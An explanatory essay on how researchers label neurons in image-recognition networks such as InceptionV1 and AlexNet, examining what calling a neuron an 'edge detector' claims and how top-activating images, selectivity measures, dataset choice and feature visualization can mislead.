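# Labelling neurons by the images that activate them, and when a group of neurons can be called an edge detector

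## What it means to say that neurons detect edges

An image-recognition network is a program that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a guess about what the picture shows. It computes this guess using several thousand small computing elements called neurons. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, determines what each neuron responds to by adjusting the neurons' settings to make the guesses more accurate. Researchers who want to know what a neuron contributes usually collect the pictures that make it respond most strongly, look for what the pictures have in common, and name the neuron after it. They then group neurons with similar names and give the group a name too, such as "curve detectors" or "edge detectors".

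Many of these names are open to dispute. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a field in which some researchers assume that meaningful neurons exist, while others suspect that the reported cases were mistakes. It counts edge detectors among the features that nearly everyone accepts, and treats detectors for ears, cars and faces as more doubtful. An edge is a place where brightness or colour changes sharply along a line, and it is hard to think of a simpler thing for a neuron to respond to. Even so, "these neurons detect edges" can mean several things, and some of them can be true of a neuron when others are not.

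### What a neuron computes

The networks in question are convolutional, which means that they apply the same small calculation at every position of the picture. A neuron holds a grid of numbers, its weights, and the grid as a whole is a filter. The network lays the filter over one patch of its input, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. This sum is the pre-activation. A last step called ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one alone:

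activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The filter then moves to the next position and repeats the calculation with the same weights, so one neuron (sometimes called a unit or channel) produces a map of activations, one for each position. A neuron "fires" when its activation rises above zero, or above a threshold the researcher has picked. In the first layer the x's are pixel values, and in every later layer they are the activations of neurons in the layer before. ReLU loses some information because it turns pre-activations of −1 and −300 both into 0, and later layers cannot recover the difference from that neuron.

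Much of the evidence about individual neurons comes from one network, InceptionV1, which *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced as GoogLeNet. It takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through 22 layers of weights. The first layer has 64 neurons, each with a filter that covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colour channels and so has 147 weights. The filter moves across the picture two pixels at a time, producing a map of 112 by 112 activations for each neuron. The design won the main image-recognition contest of 2014 by averaging the predictions of seven networks over 144 croppings of each picture. The right category was missing from the top five predictions for 6.67 percent of test pictures. A single network with a single cropping had an error of 10.07 percent.

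The pictures came from ImageNet, which in August 2014 held 14,197,122 photographs sorted into 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The contest used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million pictures for training, and gave each picture one label, the name of an object in it. None of these labels refers to edges. If InceptionV1 contains edge detectors, they arose because edges helped to distinguish objects such as huskies and teapots, and the word "edge" comes from the people who inspected the neurons afterwards. The training labels also don't record whether a given patch contains an edge, so somebody has to decide.

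How large a patch matters here depends on the neuron's depth. Its receptive field is the part of the picture that can affect its activation at one position. Write k for the width of a layer's filter and s for its stride, the number of positions it moves at each step. For a plain stack of L layers, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width of the receptive field as

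r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · s₁s₂…s_(l−1), summed over the layers l = 1 to L

Each layer widens the receptive field by its filter width minus one, multiplied by all the strides below it. In InceptionV1, the field is 7 pixels wide in the first layer, 11 in the second convolutional layer and 19 in the third. Between the first two is a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The widest fields in the next two blocks of layers are 59 and 91 pixels. A patch 7 pixels wide has room for little more than a piece of an edge. A patch 91 pixels wide can hold an eye or a stretch of fence, and in most photographs it will contain some kind of edge, whatever else it shows.

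### One activation, three patterns

A filter with three weights, (−1, 0, +1), and no bias is enough to show the difficulty. As the filter slides along a row of brightness values, it subtracts the value to the left of each position from the value to the right. On the row 0 0 0 10 10, with the filter centred on the third value, the sum is −1×0 + 0×0 + 1×10 = 10.

| Pattern | Brightness values | Output before ReLU | Output after ReLU | Peak |
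|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 0 0 10 10 | 0, 10, 10 | 0, 10, 10 | 10 |
| Smooth ramp | 0 5 10 15 20 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
| Thin line | 0 0 10 0 0 | 10, 0, −10 | 10, 0, 0 | 10 |

This filter, which textbooks present as an edge detector, responds to the step, but it responds just as strongly to the line and to the ramp, which has no sharp change. An activation of 10 is therefore not enough to tell which of the three was present. A steeper ramp, 0 10 20 30 40, gives 20, more than the step does, while a fainter step, 0 0 0 2 2, gives 2 and might fall below a threshold. The reversed step, 10 10 0 0 0, gives only negative sums and zeros, so after ReLU the neuron outputs zero even though the edge is just as sharp.

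The first filter's peak activation doesn't distinguish the step, the ramp and the line, but the network as a whole may still be able to use that filter to tell them apart. The three activation maps differ even though their peaks are equal. A second filter, (−1, 2, −1), has peaks of 10 for the step, 0 for the ramp and 20 for the line, so a later neuron that received both filters' outputs could separate all three patterns.

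In a photograph, a step in brightness might be a roof against the sky, a ramp might be the shading on a round pillar, and a line might be a telephone wire. A line is two edges close together, one from dark to light and the other from light to dark, so edge filters and line filters are easy to confuse. Texture can also change without a step in brightness. Where gravel meets smooth concrete of the same average brightness, for example, the only change may be from fine detail to none. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to this kind of change, each with a preferred direction. Someone skimming the images that activate these neurons most could easily label them "edge".

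An object boundary, where one object or surface stops and another begins, is different from an edge. A shadow on a lawn or a painted stripe produces an edge where there is no object boundary. A grey cat in front of a grey wall has a boundary but hardly any edge. A patch of gravel is full of edges, though it may contain no boundary larger than a pebble's. Because boundaries often produce edges, it is hard to tell from a collection of photographs which of the two a neuron responds to. Olah and colleagues suspect that the high-low frequency neurons help InceptionV1 find boundaries, especially where the background is out of focus. If so, a texture change would be another clue to a boundary, in addition to a brightness edge.

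### Where the name came from

The practice of naming cells after what excites them comes from physiology. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats. They projected small light and dark spots into the eye, because spots worked well on retinal cells, but for about a month the cortical cells hardly responded. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalls that they had spent hours on one cell when it went off "like a machine gun" as they slid a piece of glass with a black dot on it into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint, sharp shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and only within a narrow range of orientations. Hubel and Wiesel took months to convince themselves that this was not an optical artefact. Although the edge of the glass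 cast the shadow, the shadow itself was a dark line on a light background.

In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) studied 45 cells from 24 cats in detail, spending two to nine hours on each cell. They moved a small spot of light around and marked where it raised or lowered the cell's firing. One cell was excited by light in a narrow vertical strip and inhibited by light on either side of it. A vertical slit of light made this cell fire strongly. A horizontal slit had no effect, because it covered only a small part of the strip and larger parts of the inhibiting regions. Light over the whole field also had no effect. The cell responded like a filter with positive weights down the middle and negative weights on both sides. Another cell had only two regions, one excitatory and one inhibitory, and it fired when the border between light and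 dark fell exactly between them. Shifting the border slightly to one side stopped the response.

Three years later, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) reported on a larger sample of 303 cells. Of these, 233 were "simple", meaning that a map made with small spots allowed the physiologists to predict the response to other shapes. They had mapped 116 of the simple cells in enough detail to sort them by layout. In 78, a narrow centre lay between two opposing flanks, and the best stationary stimulus was a slit. For 21, the best stationary stimulus was a pair of parallel slits. Only 17 had one exciting and one inhibiting region side by side, and for these the best stimulus was a border between two areas of different brightness, which Hubel and Wiesel called an "edge". So about one in seven of the mapped simple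 cells was an edge cell in the strict sense, and the 1959 paper had allowed that even such cells might have a second flank too weak to show up. The other 70 cells were "complex", meaning that spot maps did not predict their responses. Many of them responded to a line of the right orientation at various places in the field, and an edge was the effective stimulus for 14. Hubel and Wiesel kept finding new varieties and deliberately avoided a rigid classification.

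Much of that care was lost when machine learning researchers took up the term. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey, opens with the cat experiment. In their account, oriented edges produced high responses in one cell, which became known as an edge detector, and the images that excited it were its "preferred stimuli", though the caption to their drawing of the same experiment describes a cell that fires for a bar of light. They then apply the procedure to artificial neurons, finding a neuron's preferred stimuli to learn what it is doing. This is a reasonable way to start, but by then people were using "edge detector" loosely for anything with an orientation, and a preferred stimulus is evidence for only part of what people take the term to mean.

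### Five claims in one sentence

Someone who says that a neuron detects edges may be making any of these claims:

1. *Reliability*: of the inputs on which the neuron fires, a large share contain an edge.
2. *Coverage*: of the inputs that contain an edge, the neuron fires on a large share.
3. *Cause*: the edge itself drives the neuron, and not something that tends to come with edges.
4. *Purity*: nothing other than an edge drives it.
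5. *Use*: later layers treat its output as information about edges.

The first two, reliability and coverage, are measured by counting, and changing the threshold to improve one tends to worsen the other. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patches contain a vertical edge. With a high threshold, a neuron fires on 50 patches, 45 of which have the edge, so its reliability is 90 percent and its coverage is 45 percent. With a lower threshold, it fires on 225 patches, 90 of which have the edge, so coverage rises to 90 percent but reliability falls to 40 percent. Neither figure means much without the threshold. Reliability also needs to be compared with chance. If the label is just "edge" and the patches are so large that 950 of the 1,000 contain one, a neuron that fired at random would be about 95 percent reliable. This is a real risk for neurons with wide receptive fields, and a more specific label, such as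 "vertical edge through the middle of the patch", reduces it.

Counting how often a neuron fires at images with edges cannot show that the edges cause it to fire. When the cat's cell fired, a slide with a black dot was moving into place, so an observer with only a list of slides and responses could reasonably have called the cell a dot detector. The cause could be identified because the dot and the shadow of the slide's edge could be presented separately. Nguyen and his co-authors give the example of a neuron that fires at a picture of a bird on a branch, where you can't tell from the picture alone whether the neuron is responding to the bird or the branch. Olah and colleagues complain that researchers lack clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that correlates strongly with an object. To test whether an edge causes the firing, a researcher has to change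 the edge and keep everything else the same, or keep the edge and change everything else.

The filter (−1, 0, +1) passes that test but fails on purity. A step activates it without any help from its surroundings, but so do the ramp and the line. Purity depends on the description, so a neuron that fails under one label may pass under a less interesting one. This filter, for example, is perfectly pure as a detector of any rise in brightness from left to right. High reliability does not establish purity. On a set of pictures with no smooth shading and no thin lines, this filter would look like a flawless edge detector, though it would still respond to ramps and lines in other pictures. Some neurons are much less pure and respond to several apparently unrelated things; researchers call them polysemantic. Strict purity cannot be proved for any neuron of interest, because nobody can try every possible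 image. For their curve detectors, Olah and colleagues settle for the weaker claim that any other effective stimuli must be rare or must produce weaker activations, which seems the most one can ask.

These four claims go no further than the neuron's output. The claim about use concerns what later layers do with that output, and it can be false even when the other four are true. For example, a neuron might respond only to vertical edges, while the next layer adds its activations to those of twenty other neurons to measure how rough a surface is. In a network trained to recover the curvature of surfaces from their shading, neurons that looked like edge or line detectors served a different purpose. The physiologists of 1959 had no practical way to follow a cell's output onward, but researchers can do this in an artificial network because every connection is recorded.

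The claims also describe different things. Reliability and coverage depend on both the neuron and the collection of pictures, so both figures can change when the collection does. Cause and purity describe the neuron regardless of which pictures it is shown. The claim about use describes the network around the neuron.

A longer study of the curve detectors in one layer of InceptionV1, published later in 2020 by the same six researchers as *Zoom In*, gives a similar list of four claims: causality, generality, purity and family. Causality means the same as cause. Generality means that the neurons respond to curves of many kinds, tight or wide, in any colour, brightness or texture. This is close to coverage, except that coverage is measured over individual cases rather than kinds. A neuron might respond to every type of edge in a set of clean drawings and still miss most of the edges in photographs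 because they are too faint. Purity is broader here than in the list above because it includes the claim that the neurons have no meaningful second function, which is partly a claim about use.

Reliability is not among the four because they thought it was easy to show that strong firing goes with curves. Use is not listed separately either, though *Zoom In* includes it among its seven arguments for curve detectors, noting that the neurons they feed respond to things such as circles and spirals. Use deserves its own entry for edges because it is weaker evidence there. A circle detector's use of curve neurons fits the curve label and few others, whereas detectors for almost anything in a picture, from fur to lettering, could use a neuron that responds to a change in brightness.

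Family is the claim that the curve neurons together span all orientations. It has no counterpart in the list of five because it describes the group as a whole. Edge detectors need a similar claim. The filter (−1, 0, +1) misses every step from light to dark, but its mirror image (+1, 0, −1) responds to exactly those steps, so the pair covers both directions. With more pairs for the other orientations, the group could respond to nearly every edge in a picture even if each neuron did not respond to most of them. So a group can be called an edge detector even if its individual neurons have low coverage. Impurity is harder to excuse, because a neuron that also fires at smooth shading will do so regardless of which other neurons are in the group.

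## Looking at the images that activate a neuron

The usual evidence for a neuron's label is a handful of pictures that activate it strongly. To find them, a researcher runs the trained network over a large collection of pictures and records the neuron's activation at every position in each one. The researcher then ranks the pictures by their highest activation, crops each one to the receptive field around its peak, and looks at the first nine or sixteen crops. If nearly all of them show an upright border between dark and light, the researcher labels the neuron "vertical edges". Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, a short teaching overview, describe asking which input makes a neuron fire most strongly as one of the most common ways to understand it. Researchers still use this approach. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*,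 chose neurons in language models partly by reading the passages that activated them most.

Images can be sorted by a neuron's peak activation or by its average activation, and the choice can change the neuron's label. Suppose a first-layer neuron's activation is 200 at one point on a roofline and 0 everywhere else in that picture, while on a brick wall it peaks at only 20 but reaches that value at half of all positions. Sorting by peak activation puts the roofline first, so the neuron could be labelled an edge neuron, while sorting by average activation puts the wall first, so it could be labelled a brick neuron.

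### How the practice took shape

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus took a sample of neurons in each layer and showed the nine crops from ImageNet's validation images that activated each one most strongly. Next to each crop they put a second image showing which parts of the crop had driven the neuron. To make it, they kept that neuron's activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's steps in reverse, back to pixels. For one neuron in the fifth layer, the nine crops seemed to have little in common, but the second images highlighted the grass in the background. Someone who looked only at the foreground objects would have found no label for this neuron or given it a wrong one.

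Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, left out the reversed images and sorted more material. They ran about 10 million candidate regions through their network, each a rectangle that a separate algorithm had proposed as a possible object. They then discarded near-duplicates and showed the 16 regions that activated each neuron most. They wanted to let the neuron "speak for itself". Some neurons responded to simple features, such as red blobs. Another responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. Sixteen regions were enough to reveal both responses in that neuron, but may not be enough for others. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the top nine images may show only one of several types of feature that activate a neuron.

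In both studies the researchers named the neurons themselves, but in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) asked strangers to do it. They used about 200,000 pictures to compare two networks of the same design, one trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and bookstores. They also measured how much of each neuron's receptive field affected its activation. For each top picture they made about 5,000 copies, each with an 11 by 11 pixel patch covered in a different place, and recorded how much the activation changed. In the scene network's first pooling layer, the theoretical field was 19 pixels wide and the measured field about 18. In the last pooling layer, the theoretical width was 195 pixels and the measured width about 72, so a crop cut to the theoretical size would contain roughly seven times the area that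 drove the neuron. This problem hardly arises for the early neurons that people call edge detectors.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw the relevant parts of each neuron's top 60 pictures. They wrote down a common theme, marked the pictures that did not fit it, and placed the theme on a scale from simple elements ("horizontal lines") up to whole scenes. Zhou and colleagues included three decoy pictures to identify careless workers. They called the share of fitting pictures the neuron's precision, and around 60 percent of the neurons in each layer had a precision above 75 percent. Early layers had more neurons labelled as simple elements and colours, and later layers had more labelled as objects. The object neurons in the scene network included 15 for buildings and 6 for different types of lamp.

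Their precision measures reliability at one very high threshold, which only the top 60 of about 200,000 pictures reach. It does not measure coverage, or reliability at lower levels of firing.

### Three neurons with the same top nine

Suppose a researcher cuts 50,000 crops from photographs, and 5,000 of them contain a vertical edge. A neuron fires strongly on 100 crops, 95 of which contain a vertical edge. Its reliability is 95 percent, and its coverage is 95 out of 5,000, or 1.9 percent. The nine crops that activate it most will probably all contain a vertical edge. The chance of this is about 62 percent if the five exceptions are scattered at random among the 100, and higher if they are among the weaker activations. A researcher who looks only at the top crops will not see the 4,905 crops that contain a vertical edge but did not make the neuron fire strongly.

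The label depends heavily on whether the neuron fires weakly on other crops, and the top nine don't show this. Here are three possibilities.

| Neuron | Weak firing, in addition to the 100 strong cases | Vertical edges among all crops it fires on | Reliability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 95 of 100 | 95% | 1.9% |
| B | 4,600 crops, 4,405 with a vertical edge | 4,500 of 4,700 | 96% | 90% |
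| C | 10,000 crops of fur and foliage, none with a vertical edge | 95 of 10,100 | 0.9% | 1.9% |

The label "vertical edges" fits neuron B. Neuron A responds to some rare kind of vertical edge, perhaps one with very high contrast or a particular colour on one side. Nearly all of neuron C's activity is a response to texture. A researcher who looks at the top nine crops will give all three neurons the same label.

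Only one crop in ten has a vertical edge, so nine crops drawn at random would all have one about once in a billion tries. That makes chance an unlikely explanation for the nine vertical edges here, but only if the researcher chose the label "vertical edge" before looking at the crops. In practice, the researcher chooses the label afterwards, based on whatever the crops share, and nine crops nearly always have some feature in common.

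### Random mixtures of neurons

If coherent top images show that a neuron stands for something, then a meaningless quantity should have incoherent ones. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tried this out. They took all the activations in a layer, multiplied each by a random number and added up the results:

score = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

Here the a's are the activations of the layer's n neurons for one picture, and the v's are random numbers that stay the same for every picture. Setting one v to 1 and the rest to 0 makes the score equal to a single neuron's activation. They then sorted pictures by the score, as one would for a neuron.

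With handwritten digits, the images that most activated single neurons had obvious themes, such as a round stroke at the bottom. Those for random mixtures of neurons had equally obvious themes, such as a loop at the lower left. The same happened with photographs in AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning in the upper layers lies in the whole set of activations rather than in individual neurons.

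Their evidence was rows of pictures that they judged by eye, with no count and no blind comparison. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) revisited the question with annotated pictures, which let a program score how well each neuron matched a named concept. Replacing AlexNet's neurons with random mixtures of them lowered the scores significantly, so individual neurons match nameable things better than random mixtures do, at least in that network. People looking at top images had missed this difference, and finding it took annotations. The wider argument about single neurons continues. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata held that most neurons in current networks can be understood, and blamed the incoherent look of InceptionV1's late layers on architectural problems, made worse by weak tools.

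Labelling a neuron an edge detector calls for a control, which is to look at the images that activate random mixtures of early-layer neurons. If those images also show tidy edges, then tidy edges are poor evidence that any particular neuron is an edge detector. This could well happen in a layer where many neurons respond to edges, because a mixture of edge filters is still a filter that responds to some arrangement of light and dark.

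### A butterfly detector that misses butterflies

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, looked beyond the images that activate each neuron most strongly. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of more than 5,000 neurons in its last three hidden layers. For each neuron they computed several measures of selectivity that other researchers had used to support conflicting conclusions.

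The strictest measure required every picture in a category to activate the neuron more than any picture outside it, and no neuron met this standard. A looser measure was the percentage of a category's pictures that activated the neuron more than any picture outside the category. The highest score was 8 percent, for monarch butterflies, although 97 percent of that neuron's top pictures were monarchs. Results were similar when Gale and colleagues allowed 5 percent of the counted pictures to come from outside the category.

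One neuron, fc6.1199, shows how far the measures can diverge. The network had correctly classified 1,241 pictures of monarchs.

| Measure | Result for fc6.1199 |
|---|---|
| Monarchs among the 60 top pictures | 59 (98%) |
| Contrast between the mean activation for monarchs and for all other pictures (1 is the maximum) | 0.92 |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate, at the best threshold | 0.82 |
| Pictures above that threshold that are not monarchs | Over 99% |
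| Monarchs that reach the top-60 threshold | 59 of 1,241 (about 5%) |
| Monarchs with an activation of exactly zero | 72 of 1,241 (5.8%) |

This neuron is a butterfly detector by the standard of Zhou and colleagues, which requires a precision above 75 percent. Yet a threshold high enough to keep out other pictures also excludes 95 percent of the monarchs. Lowering it enough to admit most of the monarchs lets in many other pictures, because monarchs make up only about one picture in 580. If just a tenth of the other pictures passed the threshold, they would number about 72,000, or about sixty for every monarch. AlexNet correctly classified all 72 monarchs that left the neuron at zero, so it did not need this neuron's firing to recognise them.

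Comparing mean activations, as in the table's second row, can also mislead. If one picture in a category activates a neuron and every other picture gives zero, the measure reaches its maximum of 1. One AlexNet neuron scored 0.94 although only 11 of its 100 top pictures belonged to the category. Gale and colleagues also asked volunteers to name images synthesized to excite each neuron. In the two hidden layers they tested, fewer than 5 percent of the neurons had images that at least 80 percent of the volunteers could recognise as an object.

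Gale and colleagues found the opposite failure in InceptionV1. Other researchers had earlier labelled some of its neurons "bus" by comparing activation maps with annotated images. Gale and colleagues tested the highest-scoring of these neurons on 100,000 images, 300 of which showed buses. It fired on 99 percent of the bus images but also on 82 percent of the others, and none of the 100 images that activated it most showed a bus.

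Gale and colleagues concede that how selective a neuron must be to count as a "detector" is a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the neuron should fire on most pictures of the category and more often on members than on non-members. None of the neurons they tested came close to meeting it. But they tested the neurons against ImageNet's categories, and a neuron may respond cleanly to something that has no category, such as an orange and black pattern. They suggest that fc6.1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs. Low coverage also need not count against a label if several neurons each respond to different pictures of the same category, as the six lamp neurons seem to. The label "monarch butterfly" fails even though 59 of 60 top pictures support it. ImageNet has no "vertical edge" category, so nobody can repeat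 this exact test for that label, which makes errors in edge labels harder to catch.

### Changing the dataset

The images that most activate a neuron depend on the dataset as well as on the neuron. The clearest demonstration uses text instead of images. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested the language model BERT on four collections of sentences. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions asked about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported a historical event, and those from novels included one about a character pulling a document out of a briefcase. A researcher who saw the top sentences from only one of these collections would have had grounds to label the neuron confidently.

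Bolukbasi and colleagues then had people look for patterns in groups of ten sentences, without telling them whether the ten were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the groups of top sentences for neurons, 82 percent of those for random mixtures of neurons, and 14 percent of the groups of random sentences. In another 38 percent of the groups of random sentences, only one annotator found a pattern. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

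They trace the effect to three causes. First, the collections occupy different regions of the model's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in one need not resemble those in another. Second, sentences with similar activations within a region tend to be about similar things, so the top ten have a theme even if the neuron does not track that theme anywhere else. Third, annotators differ in how readily they find patterns. The second cause could also explain why Szegedy's random mixtures looked so coherent.

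The label a vision neuron gets can also depend on the images used to choose it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used a program to label 123 neurons in a scene-recognition network twice, once with each of two annotated photograph collections, ADE20k and Pascal. About half of the neurons got very different labels. One was "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Other labels changed very little, for example from "plant" to "potted-plant". Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the labels differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs appear in 12 percent of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5 percent of those in ADE20k, and a neuron can't get the label "dog" from a collection with hardly any dogs in it. The program scored neurons against annotations, so the problem isn't limited to people judging top images by eye.

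Labels for early neurons should depend less on the choice of images, since almost any collection of photographs has plenty of edges, though the kinds of edge differ. A neuron's top crops might show window frames and lamp posts in pictures of cities, and trunks against the sky in pictures of forests. If the label "vertical edge" fits both sets of crops, that is some evidence for it. If the neuron also responds to something that neither collection contains, the comparison will not reveal it.

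### Below the top few

Looking at images further down the ranking often changes what a neuron appears to detect. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced a method for naming neurons automatically, found that its names fitted the top 0.1 percent of images quite well, but that images from the top 1 and 5 percent tended to show rather different things. Names for simple properties such as colours held up better than names for objects, which suggests that names for edges may hold up better too.

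*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) measured how much the lower activations matter. They switched off each neuron of ResNet-50, a later image classifier, and recorded how the network's results changed for each of 50,000 pictures. On average, the 15 pictures that most strongly activated a neuron accounted for 0.26 percent of the total change, and the top 100 for 1.5 percent. In the first layer, where one expects edge filters, the top 100 accounted for only 0.32 percent. The top tenth of the pictures accounted for 12.4 percent there, close to the 10 percent expected if every picture counted equally. Some of this evenness comes from ranking whole photographs by average activation, since nearly every photograph has edges somewhere. Even so, a label that fits only the top few pictures describes very little of what such a neuron contributes.

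A neuron can also respond to different concepts at high and lower activations. Oikarinen and Weng found one that responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. They propose describing a neuron by a weighted sum of several concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes, for language models, assigning each concept to a range of activations instead of to the whole neuron.

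### One curve neuron over its whole range

The longer 2020 study of InceptionV1's curve detectors applied this remedy to a single neuron, 3b:379 (number 379 in layer 3b). It began with the distribution of the neuron's values over ImageNet crops. The pre-activation averages about −200, so the neuron is far from firing on a typical crop. It fires on about 11 percent of crops, and the number of crops falls exponentially as the activation rises.

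The researchers then drew random crops from across this distribution. The strongest activations came from clear curves in one orientation, and weak ones from curves that were too flat, slightly turned or otherwise defective. Crops with a pre-activation near zero mostly showed straight lines or no arc at all. The most negative values came from curves that faced more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation. Neither a display of top images nor the activations after ReLU could have shown this last group, which suggests that the neuron depends on which way a curve bends and does not respond to just any busy outline.

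Knowing how strongly a crop activated the neuron may lead someone to see a curve in it. One of the researchers therefore labelled more than 800 crops by hand without seeing the activations. The crops came in equal numbers from successive bands of activation, each 100 units wide, and the researcher sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. The labels agreed well with the activations. At high activations nearly all the crops were labelled as curves, while at low activations many were labelled as unrelated. After hundreds of curves, the researcher also had trouble telling faint curves in the crops from afterimages.

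Coverage is hard to measure. When the researchers weighted the labels by how often each level of activation occurs, the neuron fired weakly or not at all on most of the crops labelled as curves. The neuron does not fire on so many crops that even a low rate of labelling error can greatly inflate the number of curves it seems to miss. For example, if it does not fire on 890,000 crops out of a million and the labeller wrongly calls one in a hundred of those a curve, the errors add 8,900 false misses. The researchers therefore decided not to publish a graph of reliability against coverage, and the neuron's coverage in photographs remains unknown.

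Instead they measured how much of the neuron's total activation comes from curves, so that each crop counts in proportion to its activation. Suppose that out of 1,000 crops, 890 give 0, 100 give 20 and 10 give 300. The ten strong crops are only 9 percent of those that activate the neuron, but they supply 3,000 of the 5,000 units of activation, or 60 percent. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together supplied 55 percent of the expected activation. The researchers consider this figure conservative and attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They may be right, but 45 percent is a large share to explain this way, and the case for even a well-studied neuron is much weaker once weak activations are counted.

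To study individual crops, the researchers used attribution, which divides a neuron's response among its inputs. The pre-activation is a weighted sum, so the exact contribution of each neuron in the layer below is its activation multiplied by its weight. For example, a lower neuron with an activation of 30 and a weight of 2 contributes 60. The researchers turned these contributions back into an image to see which shapes in the crop had excited or inhibited the neuron.

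Many of the crops that excite 3b:379 most are pictures of clocks, so someone who saw only those might call it a clock detector. The attribution images showed that the neuron was responding to curves in the pictures. They also showed faint curves in many weakly activating crops that the labeller had marked as unrelated. The researchers think the labeller missed these curves, and say that in such cases the neuron is better at finding curves than a person is. This reasoning may be somewhat circular, because attribution shows which lower-layer signals drove the neuron. If those signals wrongly indicated a curve, the attribution image would still show one. The attribution images are good evidence against the clock label, but weaker evidence that every faint curve is real.

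For 4a:406, a neuron in the next layer, the photographs led to a correction in the other direction. Its responses to curves at different angles suggested that it detected upward-facing curves, but it also showed some confusing activity at two other angles. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. A rim seen that way is an ellipse, which curves in more than one direction, and this would account for the extra angles. The researchers decided that the neuron is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and they use it as an example of how subjective such labels can be at the depth where a network moves from abstract shapes to objects.

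## Synthesizing an image that excites a neuron

A photograph that strongly activates a neuron usually contains many details that don't affect it. For example, the clocks that excite curve neuron 3b:379 have hands and numerals as well as round rims. To leave such details out, researchers can build an image from scratch, gradually changing its pixels to increase the neuron's activation. The resulting image is called a feature visualization, and the procedure is called activation maximization. Dumitru Erhan and three co-authors introduced the procedure in 2009. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) described the version that most later studies tested, and they published an image for every channel of InceptionV1.

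### Following the gradient

Activation maximization keeps the trained network's weights fixed and changes the picture, starting from random noise. For each pixel, the computer works out how much the neuron's activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. These numbers together are the gradient, and the computer moves all the pixels a small distance along it. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes one step as

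x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

where x is the image, a is the activation and η sets the size of the step. After a few thousand steps the image usually shows a recognizable pattern. The climb finds only a local peak, so a different patch of noise can lead to a different image.

For the filter (−1, 0, +1) from the opening section, the gradient at a single position is the filter itself. If brightness runs from 0 to 10 and the starting noise is 4, 7, 5, each step of size 1 darkens the left pixel by 1 and brightens the right pixel by 1, until they reach their limits. After five steps the pixels are 0, 7, 10, and the output has risen from 1 to 10. The middle pixel keeps its random value because it has no effect on the neuron. The image therefore correctly gives no sign of a preference between a sharp step and a gradual ramp, since the neuron responds equally to both when their outer pixels are the same.

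The picture also depends on what the researcher chooses to maximize. This can be the activation at a single position or, as *Feature Visualization* used for most of its images, the average over the neuron's whole activation map. For an edge filter, the two can give different pictures. On a row of eight pixels, the single step 0 0 0 0 10 10 10 10 produces an activation of 10 at two of the six filter positions, while the stripes 0 0 10 10 0 0 10 10 produce it at four. Maximizing the average therefore favours stripes, and someone who sees them could label the neuron "stripes" or "texture" even though the neuron compares only two pixels at a time.

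### Why the image needs restraints

With no restraints, the procedure tends to produce fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly and looks like nothing. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert don't fully understand why. They trace part of it to pooling and to filters that move more than one pixel at a time, both of which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They also see a close relation to adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty from the activation, which *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) writes in the general form

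x* = the image x that maximizes a(x) − λR(x)

R measures how unnatural the image is, by whatever standard the researcher picks, and λ sets how much that counts.

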